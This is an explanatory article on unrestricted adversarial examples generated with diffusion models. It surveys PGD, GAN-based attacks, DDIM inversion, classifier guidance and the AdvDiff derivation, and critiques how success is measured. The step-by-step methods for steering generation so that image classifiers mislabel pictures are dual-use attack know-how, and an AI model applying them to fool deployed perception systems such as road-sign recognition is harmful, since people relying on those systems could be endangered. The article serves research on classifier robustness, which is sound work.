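# Unrestricted adversarial examples made with diffusion models

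## What is an unrestricted adversarial example, and why use a diffusion model to make one?

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list ("mushroom", "stop sign"), along with a confidence for every label on the list. An adversarial example is an image made so that the classifier labels it wrongly while people still label it correctly. Researchers first made such images by changing the pixels of a photograph very slightly. An unrestricted adversarial example must still meet both conditions, but there is no fixed limit on how much its pixels can differ from those of an original image, and there may be no original at all. Since 2023, a growing number of attacks have made these images with diffusion models, the family of image generators that includes Stable Diffusion.

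### Attacks that keep the change small

A computer stores a colour picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, so a picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 150,528 of them. A norm-bounded attack looks for a change to this list that makes the classifier wrong but is no larger than a set limit, usually written $\varepsilon$. Different norms measure the size of the change differently. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, the $L_2$ norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed lists, and the $L_0$ norm is the number of values that changed. Under the common $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, each colour value can change by at most 8 on its scale of 0 to 255.

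The standard attack of this kind is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give its update as

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the classifier's weights and $S$ the set of allowed changes. The loss $L$ grows as the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. Its gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which a small change to each colour value would raise the loss. The attack keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by a small step $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls any value past the limit back to it, and the attack repeats both steps. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of the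 full size $\varepsilon$.

Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, which helps explain why it became the standard benchmark. For the same reason, they used PGD in a defence called adversarial training, which trains the network on PGD-altered images instead of clean ones. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Any protection covers only changes inside $S$, and Mądry and colleagues noted that the field needed fuller notions of visual similarity than their $L_\infty$ limit.

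### What the attacker knows

PGD needs the classifier's weights to compute the gradient. The setting is called white-box if the attacker has the weights and black-box if not. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the black-box setting as much closer to real conditions. Without the weights, an attacker can send the target model many images and use its answers to build the attack, or can build the attack on a surrogate, a different classifier to which the attacker has full access. If the target model then makes the same mistake as the surrogate, the attack is said to transfer.

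Transfer is never guaranteed. Chen and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs with MI-FGSM, a norm-bounded attack that adds momentum to the repeated gradient steps, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. ResNet-50's own accuracy fell from 92.7% to zero. Accuracy fell from 88.7% to 19.9% on VGG-19, a broadly similar network, but only from 93.7% to 67.3% on ViT-B, which has a quite different architecture. The usual explanation is that the altered pixels fit the surrogate's quirks too closely.

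A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs one chosen wrong label, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong label counts.

### Dropping the limit

A norm limit is meant to keep people from noticing the change, or at least to ensure that the picture still shows the same thing. But pixel distance can overstate or understate what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel, or slightly warming its lighting, may change hundreds of thousands of values without anyone minding. Chen and colleagues show examples in which norm-bounded attacks leave a visible, grainy pattern even though no single value has changed much. *ScoreAdv*, a diffusion attack from 2025, gives this mismatch as the reason researchers turned to unrestricted attacks, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), which uses adversarial images to protect the location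 of a photograph, describes unrestricted attacks as less intrusive.

A simpler objection is that attackers don't have to stay within the limit. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a stop sign. Instead of putting stickers on an existing sign, someone who wants to mislead a car could make a new one, smaller or in another font, as long as drivers still recognise it.

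Their definition follows from this. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of all images that look realistic to people, $o(x)$ the label that people would give to image $x$, and $f(x)$ the classifier's label. The unrestricted adversarial examples are then

$$A_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

A norm-bounded adversarial example is a member of $A_u$ that also lies within distance $\varepsilon$ of a correctly classified test image with the same true label. $A_u$ even includes ordinary photographs that the classifier gets wrong with no attacker involved, so the useful thing is a method that finds such images on demand. A slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but an unrestricted example may have no original, and then somebody has to establish what it shows.

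Song and colleagues' method used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks are trained against each other. A generator turns a list of random numbers $z$, called a latent code, into an image, and a discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Their version also took a class label as input and included an auxiliary classifier. After training, they froze the generator $g$ and searched for a code that minimised the sum of three terms. The main term, $-\log f(y_{\text{target}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}}))$, falls as the target model assigns a higher probability to the wrong label. The second keeps $z$ close to a random starting code, so that the search does not produce the same image every time. The third is lower when the auxiliary classifier still assigns the image to the right class. This third term works as intended only if the auxiliary classifier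 does not make the same mistakes as the target model, which Song and colleagues present as a hypothesis.

Their explanation of why such a search should succeed extends a familiar account of norm-bounded attacks. If a classifier's score is roughly a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, shifting every value by $\varepsilon$ in its most damaging direction changes the score by something like $\varepsilon n$, which can be large even when $\varepsilon$ is small because $n$ is enormous. If the score is also roughly linear in the $m$ numbers of the latent code, small shifts in those numbers add up in the same way.

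On MNIST, Song and colleagues attacked two classifiers with certified defences, meaning that a mathematical proof limits how often any attack under a given size can succeed. For changes of up to 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, the limits were 35.0% for one classifier and 5.8% for the other. The GAN images had success rates of 86.6% and 88.8%. These rates count only images that fooled the classifier, and give the share that a majority of five crowd workers assigned to the intended digit. The results don't contradict the proofs, which don't cover changes of this kind. The method did worse on the digit 1, for which workers accepted only about half of the images (48.3% and 57.3%).

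Song and colleagues tested PGD with a looser limit, raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.31 for one certified classifier and 0.2 for the other, until its success rate roughly matched that of their GAN attack. They then showed people an attack image beside a real one and asked which was synthetic. People picked out the PGD images 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, and the GAN images 76.8% and 78.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the GAN images were harder to spot but still usually detected. Transfer was modest. GAN images that fooled one adversarially trained digit classifier lowered an ordinary ResNet's accuracy from 99.3% to 92.7%, or to 73.8% when the attack also added a little pixel noise.

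Song and colleagues treat an earlier GAN attack, which maps an existing image to a GAN code and searches nearby, as a special case of their own framework. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) found a serious weakness in their 2018 method. Because the generator stays fixed, a classifier trained on the attack images soon learns to handle everything the search can reach. The 2019 attack instead trains the generator against the target model, and ordinary adversarial training did not stop it in the paper's tests.

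### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and generates a new picture by removing noise from pure static. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version on which most later work builds, known as DDPM. It begins with a forward process that spoils a training image $x_0$ over $T = 1000$ steps, adding a little Gaussian noise at each one. The amount at step $t$ is $\beta_t$, which rises from 0.0001 to 0.02. With $\alpha_t = 1 - \beta_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ for the product of all the $\alpha$ values up to step $t$, there is a shortcut to any step:

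$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

A noised image is thus a weighted mixture of the original and random noise. Under this schedule, the weight on the original is about 0.28 at step 500 and about 0.006 at step 1,000, when almost nothing of the picture remains.

Each training step picks an image, a random step $t$ and some random noise, and uses the shortcut to mix them into $x_t$. A network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ then estimates the noise that was added, and the loss is the squared error of that estimate. Unlike a GAN, this training needs no opposing network.

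The reverse process then turns noise into an image. It starts from pure noise $x_T$ and applies, step after step,

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t \xi$$

Each step subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and adds a small amount $\sigma_t\xi$ of fresh noise (none at the last step). Because of the fresh noise, the same starting point leads to different pictures on different runs.

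Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, removed the randomness. (This is Jiaming Song; Yang Song led the 2018 GAN attack.) Their sampler, DDIM, uses the same trained network. At every step it first works out what the finished image would be if the current noise prediction were exactly right,

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

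and then mixes that estimate with the predicted noise at the next, lower noise level:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

The sampler can produce images in 20 to 100 steps with quality comparable to the full 1,000. More important for attacks, the starting noise now completely determines the final image. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) starts from this property.

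Because the noise determines the image, the DDIM update can be run backwards to estimate which noise would have produced a given photograph. This process, called DDIM inversion, goes from $x_0$ up to $x_T$ or to some step in between. It is approximate because going from $x_t$ to $x_{t+1}$ requires the noise prediction at $x_{t+1}$, which is not yet available. The prediction at $x_t$ is used instead, and smaller steps make this substitution more accurate. When Song, Meng and Ermon encoded CIFAR-10 test images and rebuilt them, the mean squared error per colour value, on a scale of 0 to 1, was 0.014 with 10 steps, 0.0009 with 100 and 0.0001 with 1,000.

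All of this happens on full-size pixel arrays, which takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reported that training the most powerful pixel-based models takes 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor. They ran the diffusion on compressed images instead, using an autoencoder trained once beforehand. Its encoder compresses an image $x$ to $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, and its decoder restores it as $\mathcal{D}(z)$. Shrinking each side by a factor of 8, for instance, turns a 512 by 512 picture into a 64 by 64 grid. The model adds and removes noise on $z$, and the decoder produces the pixels at the end. In work on attacks, "latent code" can mean this compressed representation, a noised version of it, or the noised pixels of a model that has no autoencoder.

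Text enters through cross-attention. A language network turns the prompt into one vector per word or word fragment, and at several layers of the denoising network each location in the image computes how strongly it matches each of those vectors:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the image features, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text, and $d$ is the length of a key. The softmax term produces a map over the image for each word. *A-STAR* (2023) shows these maps for the words "cat" and "bird", and each map is strongest where that animal appears. This type of diffusion model therefore holds a rough record of which region belongs to which word, and an attacker can read or alter that record.

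The remaining ingredient is guidance, which strengthens the pull towards a wanted class. In classifier guidance, a method of Dhariwal and Nichol, a separate classifier $p_\phi$ looks at the half-denoised image, and the sampler shifts the mean $\mu$ of each step towards images that this classifier would assign to class $y$:

$$\hat\mu = \mu + s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(y \mid x_t)$$

The scale $s$ sets how hard it pushes. Classifier-free guidance does without the extra classifier. The diffusion model trains both with labels and with the label left blank ($\varnothing$), and the sampler exaggerates the difference between its two predictions:

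$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid \varnothing) + w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid y) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid \varnothing)\big)$$

At $w = 1$ this is the plain labelled prediction, and larger values push further towards the class. Some papers instead write $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid y) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid \varnothing)$, where $w$ is smaller by one for the same setting. *AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) presents both kinds of guidance as the groundwork for its attack. An attack can exploit classifier guidance because the formula works just as well with a wrong label.

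### Why attackers moved from GANs to diffusion models

The most common reason given for using diffusion models instead of GANs is image quality. Song, Kushman and colleagues tested their GAN attack on digits and faces, but Dai and colleagues report that GAN-based attacks do poorly on harder collections such as ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of everyday photographs. Rombach and colleagues had already observed that GANs produced good results mostly on data of limited variety. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026), which covers attacks on laser-scanner perception, also attributes the switch to diffusion models' better record at generating images.

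Dai and colleagues also argue that the way diffusion models generate images makes them better suited to the attack than GANs. A GAN's generator trains only on codes drawn from a normal distribution. An attack changes such a code along the target model's gradient, which may move it into a region the generator wasn't trained on. The code is also short, so a modest change to it can alter the image a great deal. The resulting image may be distorted, or it may actually show a different class, in which case the classifier is right and the attack has failed. A diffusion model lets the attacker spread the change over many denoising steps, each making a slight change to a much larger array of numbers.

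This argument is partly persuasive, but the difference seems to be one of degree. The noise predictor wasn't trained on samples altered to fool a classifier either. Dai and colleagues make nearly the same criticism of earlier diffusion attacks, which add PGD-style gradients during denoising and, in their view, degrade the image. We would need to measure whether small changes keep an image close to natural ones.

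Chen and colleagues, who developed DiffAttack, stress that diffusion models tend to produce natural-looking images and that denoising removes much of the visible graininess that pixel attacks leave. They report beating "GAN-based" attacks, but those attacks use networks trained to output perturbations, whereas the 2018 method searches over codes. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether diffusion models are better generators for that search.

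Diffusion models are also convenient because attackers can use existing ones without retraining them. DiffAttack runs on the public Stable Diffusion model, and AdvDiff also uses existing diffusion models. Pretrained GANs were available too, and the 2019 attack started from one, but Stable Diffusion learned from a vast number of captioned pictures, so it covers far more subjects and accepts a text prompt. However, diffusion models are slower than GANs. Song, Meng and Ermon report that on one Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics card, a DDPM needed about 20 hours to produce 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, while a GAN needed less than a minute. DDIM is 10 to 50 times faster than DDPM, but Chen and colleagues still list the computation required among the main drawbacks of diffusion-based attacks.

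## What counts as a successful attack when no norm limits the change?

A norm limit nearly guarantees that an attacked image keeps its original label, so nobody has to look at the image. Without a limit, an attack's success rate depends a good deal on how carefully people check what each image shows.

The guarantee from a norm limit covers only a tiny fraction of possible images. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) calculates that fraction for one 229 by 229 test picture. With a limit of 16, each pixel can take roughly 32 of its 256 possible values, so the images within the limit make up about $(1/8)^{52441}$ of all pictures of that size. This figure exaggerates what a norm limit leaves out in practice, because nearly all the remaining pictures are meaningless static.

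### A definition with a hidden premise

The definition that Song and colleagues gave in 2018 compares the classifier's label $f(x)$ with $o(x)$, the label that people would give. A program can compute $f(x)$ but not $o(x)$. Later work on generators often puts the requested label in its place. Dai and colleagues write

$$A_{\text{UAE}} = \{x \in \mathcal{G}(z_{\text{adv}}, y) \mid y \neq f(x)\}$$

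where $\mathcal{G}$ is the generator, $z_{\text{adv}}$ the altered noise or latent code, and $y$ the class that the attacker requested. Dai and colleagues add in words that people should still see class $y$, but nothing in the formula requires this. It agrees with the 2018 definition only if the generator really produced class $y$, that is, if $o(\mathcal{G}(z_{\text{adv}}, y)) = y$ for every code the attack uses.

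Suppose an attacker requests a handwritten 4 and adjusts the code until the classifier outputs 9. The attack has worked if the picture still looks like a 4. But the adjustments may have closed the top of the digit, so that the picture now shows a 9 and the classifier is right. This case, called a flipped label, still counts as a success under the formula, as does a smudge that nobody would call a digit.

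Song and colleagues note that with an ideal generator, an attacker could find every adversarial example by listing the codes for which the classifier disagrees with the requested label. For imperfect generators they argue, under assumptions they call relatively strong, that such a disagreement is more likely to be the classifier's mistake than the generator's. This is only partly reassuring, because an attack searches for any disagreement, including those that arise when the generator draws the wrong digit.

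### New images and edited photographs

Attacks that edit a photograph have an advantage because people have already labelled the photograph. In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) look for an image $x_{\text{adv}}$ that is "naturally similar" to the original $x$ but that the target model does not assign to $y$, the label of $x$. This criterion assumes that $y$ is still the correct label after the edit.

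The condition that an edited picture must still show its original subject has no formula and is easy to break. Jiang and colleagues report that slight changes to a diffusion model's latent code can change what the picture shows. They also found that optimising for similarity and attack strength together tends to increase strength by reducing similarity. If an edit gives a wolf the coat and muzzle of a husky and the classifier labels it "husky", it is hard to say the classifier made a mistake.

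Some attacks fall between the two kinds. Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, generate a new image for class $y$ but can blend in the important regions of a reference photograph $x^{\text{ref}}$. Their attack is targeted, so their definition requires one particular wrong label:

$$A_{\text{UAE}} = \{x_{\text{adv}} \in \mathcal{G}(z_{\text{adv}}, y, x^{\text{ref}}) \mid f(x_{\text{adv}}) = y_{\text{tar}}\}$$

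Using a reference photograph of the right class should make the attack less likely to change the image's true class, but the formula still assumes that $y$ is correct. Targeted attacks are especially likely to change the true class, since the simplest way to make a good classifier output "husky" is to generate an image of one.

### Asking people what the picture shows

The most direct check is to ask people. Song and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw ten images at a time, with one button for every possible label and an "N/A" button for images that looked illegitimate or belonged to no class. Song and colleagues also tested the workers on ordinary MNIST digits, and 99.6% of the five-person majority votes matched the known labels.

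Besides attacking certified classifiers, Song and colleagues ran targeted attacks on adversarially trained ones, making 100 images for each pair of true and target labels. Judged by the workers' labels, the attacks succeeded 85.2% of the time on MNIST, 84.2% on photographs of house numbers and 91.1% on faces sorted by gender. The researchers chose these datasets partly because workers would find them easy to label, and avoided CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures because those would be harder. ImageNet, which most diffusion attacks use, is far harder to check with workers because few people could reliably choose among 1,000 classes, many of them similar breeds or species.

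Dai and colleagues showed 20 participants 50 MNIST images from AdvDiff and 50 from the 2018 GAN method, five per digit, and asked them to mark those whose label had flipped. Participants reported a flip in 425 of 1,000 judgements for the GAN and 102 of 1,000 for AdvDiff. The gap is large, but the study covers only 50 images per method, all of them 28 by 28 pixel digits, while most of the paper's comparisons are on ImageNet. People who know that they are looking for flipped labels may also find more of them than people who simply name the digit.

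### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown and colleagues proposed a much stricter test, a public contest. Defenders would submit classifiers that answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers, with full access to the code and weights, could submit any picture that plainly showed a bird or a bicycle. A classifier could abstain on as many attack images as it liked, but one confident wrong answer would break it. To rule out models that always abstain, the rules required correct answers on 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures.

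At least three paid labellers would review each attack image, and all of them had to agree. They were to choose "definitely yes" or "definitely no" only if confident that no other labeller would answer the opposite. The bird or bicycle also had to be real (no toys or drawings), be completely visible and fill at least half the picture. Defenders who found an accepted image ambiguous could appeal to a review board. The first classifier to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money, and attackers would share the rest.

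Unanimity is a much harder standard than a majority vote. If each labeller independently has a 70% chance of accepting an unclear image, a majority of five will accept it about 84% of the time, but three labellers will all accept it only about 34% of the time. Requiring unanimity suits a contest in which one image decides the outcome, but it discards some images that most people would recognise.

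The full contest apparently never opened. Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up with fixed attacks. Two changed pixels, and another rotated and shifted the image. According to a copy of the project page in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, an entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato from December 2019 scored 100% against all of them. In April 2020 the organisers were checking this entry and preparing to launch the main contest. The project's code last changed on 17 September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a listing updated in December 2025. A perfect warm-up score was never meant to prove that a classifier was robust. Brown and colleagues had themselves shown that adding random noise to the input and rounding the output to 0 or 1 stops both pixel attacks without making the classifier any more robust.

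### From the reported rate to the real one

Most papers report the attack success rate, the share of attack images that the classifier labels differently from the intended class. This rate doesn't account for whether people agree that the images show the intended class, or how often the classifier would have been wrong without the attack. Suppose a classifier assigns another class to 900 of 1,000 attack images. The success rate is 90%, even if people judge that 180 of those 900 don't show the intended class and the classifier also errs on 120 of 1,000 images made without an attack.

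| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reported success rate | 900 / 1,000 | 90% |
| Valid share of the images that fooled the classifier | 720 / 900 | 80% |
| Valid success rate | 720 / 1,000 | 72% |
| Error rate without an attack | 120 / 1,000 | 12% |
| Gain from the attack | 72% − 12% | 60 points |

The gain is 60 points only if all 120 baseline images show the intended class. If people rejected 30 of them, the valid baseline would be 9% and the gain 63 points. Song and colleagues' human-checked rates against the certified classifiers correspond to the 80% figure, not the 72%, so they cannot be compared directly with a rate that counts every attempt.

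As a baseline for their tests, Jiang and colleagues measured the error rates of ten classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with no attack. The rates ranged from 3.5% to 12.1% and averaged 6.83%. When they rebuilt the photographs with their adjusted diffusion model, without attacking them, the average rose slightly to 7.60%. For attacks that edit photographs, this comparison separates errors caused by the generator from errors caused by the attack.

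Defences can raise the baseline error rate much further. DiffPure, for example, adds noise to an input and denoises it before classification. Jiang and colleagues found that a classifier behind DiffPure misclassified 15.4% of unattacked photographs. An older texture attack called tAdv had a success rate of 21.2% against the same defence, 5.8 percentage points higher.

Subtracting one rate from the other is still a rough correction. For edited photographs, a better method is to keep only those the classifier labels correctly before the edit, then count how many it gets wrong afterwards. For new images, researchers can run the generator twice from the same prompt and noise, once with the attack and once without. The attack and the baseline should also get the same number of tries. If the classifier mislabels 12% of images generated without an attack, someone who draws five of them independently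 will find at least one that fools it about 47% of the time. Dai and colleagues' procedure makes up to five passes on ImageNet and keeps a result that reaches the chosen wrong label. Those passes are not independent draws, and one particular wrong label is much harder to hit by chance, but a fair baseline would still allow five passes.

### What automated scores leave out

Human labelling costs money and time, so papers usually add automated scores of image quality. None of the common ones checks the label.

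The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. Inception, a network trained to classify ImageNet, turns each image into a list of features. The score then compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the features in the real set ($r$) and the generated set ($g$):

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

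A lower Fréchet Inception distance (FID) is better. If an attacker requested 500 cats and 500 dogs, and the attack turned every cat into a dog and every dog into a cat, the FID could stay exactly the same. FID also doesn't evaluate individual images. Because its features come from the Inception classifier, an attack that happens to fool that network could worsen the score without any change that people would notice. Dai and colleagues observed this problem with the Inception score, a related measure that uses the same network's label predictions.

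Precision and recall also compare the features of real and generated images. Precision is the share of generated images that fall close to real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall close to generated ones, so precision roughly measures realism and recall measures variety. Dai and colleagues read a rise in recall under attack as a sign of flipped labels. For BigGAN, a large image generator, precision fell from 0.95 to 0.81 under attack and recall rose from 0.21 to 0.35, which fits their reading. But for SAGAN, another GAN, precision rose as well, from 0.50 to 0.58. Greater variety can also raise recall, and neither score depends on the requested label, so these results are at best indirect evidence of flipped labels.

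Other scores compare an attack image with its original. The structural similarity index (SSIM) goes through small windows of the two images $x$ and $x'$ and compares their average brightness $\mu$, their contrast $\sigma$ and the way their pixels vary together $\sigma_{xx'}$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x') = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{x'}^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{x'}^2 + c_2)}$$

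The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by very small numbers, and identical images score 1. SSIM can drop when the whole picture shifts harmlessly, yet barely change when its colours do. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, a recolouring attack called cAdv had the highest SSIM, 0.98, although they judged that its colours made the pictures less authentic.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares features of the original and adversarial images at several layers of a neural network, using weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. A score of 0 means no difference. LPIPS usually matches human perception better than pixel distance does, but a small edit to the one detail that separates two species may barely change the score. A large change of background can raise it a lot without changing the correct label. An image made from scratch has no original. The nearest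 substitute is the image that the same generator would have made from the same noise without the attack.

No-reference scores are computed from one image alone. BRISQUE measures how closely local brightness patterns resemble those of undistorted photographs. TReS and CNN-IQA are networks that predict quality ratings, and NIMA-AVA predicts how attractive people would find a photograph. A sharp, well-lit picture of the wrong animal can score well on all of them. Jiang and colleagues' strongest attack scored 5.39 on NIMA-AVA and 0.67 on CNN-IQA, above the 4.99 and 0.58 of the untouched photographs. Rebuilding the photographs without an attack also raised the scores, to 5.13 and 0.63, so at least part of the improvement comes from the diffusion model's tendency to produce polished pictures.

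Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that numerical scores cannot fully measure visual consistency, and also compare sample images by eye. They judge that their attack keeps the structure and colours of the original and makes subtle changes, mostly in the background. Ratings from outside judges who did not know which attack had made each image would be stronger evidence.

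## How is image generation steered towards an image the classifier gets wrong?

An attacker with white-box access can turn classifier guidance into an attack, called adversarial guidance, by using the target model as the guiding classifier and choosing a wrong class, such as "acorn", to guide towards. The diffusion model still receives the correct class, such as "mushroom", as its label input. Each step therefore denoises towards a mushroom, and the target model's gradient then shifts the result slightly towards an image that the target model would label "acorn". AdvDiff is a good place to start because it gives the full derivation.

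### From Bayes' rule to a guided step

Let $y$ be the class that the picture should show and $y_a$ the wrong label that the attacker wants. An ordinary denoising step draws $x_{t-1}$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. The attacker needs a different distribution, one that also takes account of the target model's answer. For a candidate image $x^*$, Bayes' rule gives

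$$p(x^* \mid x_t, y_a) = \frac{p(y_a \mid x^*, x_t)\; p(x^* \mid x_t)}{p(y_a \mid x_t)}$$

The factor $p(x^* \mid x_t)$ is the ordinary denoising step. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it can be ignored. For the remaining factor, Dai and colleagues use the probability $p_f(y_a \mid x^*)$ that the target model itself outputs. In logarithms,

$$\log p(x^* \mid x_t, y_a) = -\frac{\lVert x^* - \mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \log p_f(y_a \mid x^*) + \text{constant}$$

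The middle term is a whole neural network and has no simple form. But one denoising step moves the image only a little, so a straight-line approximation around $\mu$ may be good enough:

$$\log p_f(y_a \mid x^*) \approx \log p_f(y_a \mid \mu) + (x^* - \mu)\cdot g, \qquad g = \nabla_{\mu} \log p_f(y_a \mid \mu)$$

With this approximation, completing the square turns the whole expression into

$$-\frac{\lVert x^* - (\mu + \sigma_t^2 g)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

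This is again a normal distribution with the same variance, but its mean has moved by $\sigma_t^2 g$. The sampler can therefore take its usual step and add the shift afterwards. Dai and colleagues also multiply the shift by a scale $s$, and they compute the gradient at $x_{t-1}$ instead of $\mu$ because the two should be close:

$$x_{t-1}^* = x_{t-1} + s\,\sigma_t^2\, g_{t-1}, \qquad g_{t-1} = \nabla_x \log p_f(y_a \mid x) \ \text{ at } \ x = x_{t-1}$$

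Bayes' rule gives $s = 1$. Using any other value has the same effect as replacing $p_f$ with $p_f^{\,s}$, so the 0.7 that Dai and colleagues chose for ImageNet slightly weakens the target model's influence.

To see how large such a shift is, suppose a picture has a single colour value $x$ and the target model gives the wrong label a probability of $p_f = 1/(1+e^{-4(x-1)})$. At $x = 0.80$ this is 0.31, and the slope of $\log p_f$ is $4(1-p_f) = 2.76$. With $\sigma_t^2 = 0.04$ (twice the largest variance in the usual DDPM schedule) and $s = 0.7$, the shift is $0.04 \times 0.7 \times 2.76 \approx 0.077$. This moves the value to about 0.877 and raises the wrong label's probability to 0.38. The random noise in the same step has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the shift is hard to distinguish from the changes the sampler makes anyway. The attack relies on many small shifts in a consistent direction.

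The shift also shrinks as the wrong label becomes more probable. When that label's probability reaches 0.95, the slope in this example is only 0.2 and the shift is less than 0.006.

In AdvDiff's untargeted version, the push doesn't fade as the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong label. It follows $-\nabla \log p_f(y \mid x)$, away from the correct label, and is strongest when the classifier is already wrong. In the same example, with only two labels, the slope is four times the wrong label's probability, so it rises from 1.24 to 3.8 as that probability approaches 0.95. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that moving away from a label departs from the normal diffusion process and lowers image quality. Bayes' rule would instead call for the gradient of $\log(1 - p_f(y \mid x))$, which does fade.

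### Starting again from better noise

AdvDiff's second device changes the noise from which the picture starts. After a full run, the target model classifies the finished image $x_0$, and the gradient at that image is added to the starting noise:

$$x_T \leftarrow x_T + \bar\sigma_T^2\, a\, \nabla_{x_0} \log p_f(y_a \mid x_0)$$

Here $a$ is a second scale, and $\bar\sigma_T^2 = 1 - \bar\alpha_T$ is close to 1. Dai and colleagues call this noise sampling guidance. The complete procedure is:

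1. Draw random noise $x_T$.
2. Take one denoising step with classifier-free guidance towards $y$.
3. Give the result to the target model and add the scaled gradient of $\log p_f(y_a \mid x_{t-1})$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the image $x_0$ is finished.
5. Classify $x_0$, and keep it if its label is $y_a$.
6. Update the starting noise with the gradient at $x_0$ and return to step 2, until $N$ passes are complete.

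On ImageNet, Dai and colleagues use 200 denoising steps, $N = 5$ and $a = 0.5$.

The justification for the noise update is much weaker than the one for the individual steps. The update uses the same straight-line approximation, but between $x_0$ and $x_T$, which are about as far apart as any two images in the process. Calculating how a change to $x_T$ affects the final label would require carrying the gradient back through all 200 steps. AdvDiff instead adds the gradient at $x_0$ directly to $x_T$, value by value, as though each value of the noise controlled the corresponding value of the picture. This takes much less computation, but it doesn't guarantee that the next image will move in the intended direction.

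The noise update also seems to matter less than the guided steps. Dai and colleagues found that the guided steps alone succeeded most of the time. Extra passes raised the success rate but disturbed the starting noise and lowered image quality. Setting $s$ to 10 produced noisy textures, and setting $a$ to 10 produced noisy images.

### A target model trained on clean images

Dai and colleagues present their derivation as the theoretical support that earlier diffusion attacks lacked. The algebra for a single step is sound, but one of its inputs is questionable. Bayes' rule needs the probability that the finished picture will get the label $y_a$, given the half-denoised image. AdvDiff substitutes the probability that the target model outputs for the half-denoised image itself. Dhariwal and Nichol could do this because they trained their guiding classifier on noised images. An attacker cannot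 retrain the target model, which is normally trained on clean photographs. Given an image that is mostly noise, it still returns 1,000 probabilities and a gradient, but these have little to do with what the finished picture will show.

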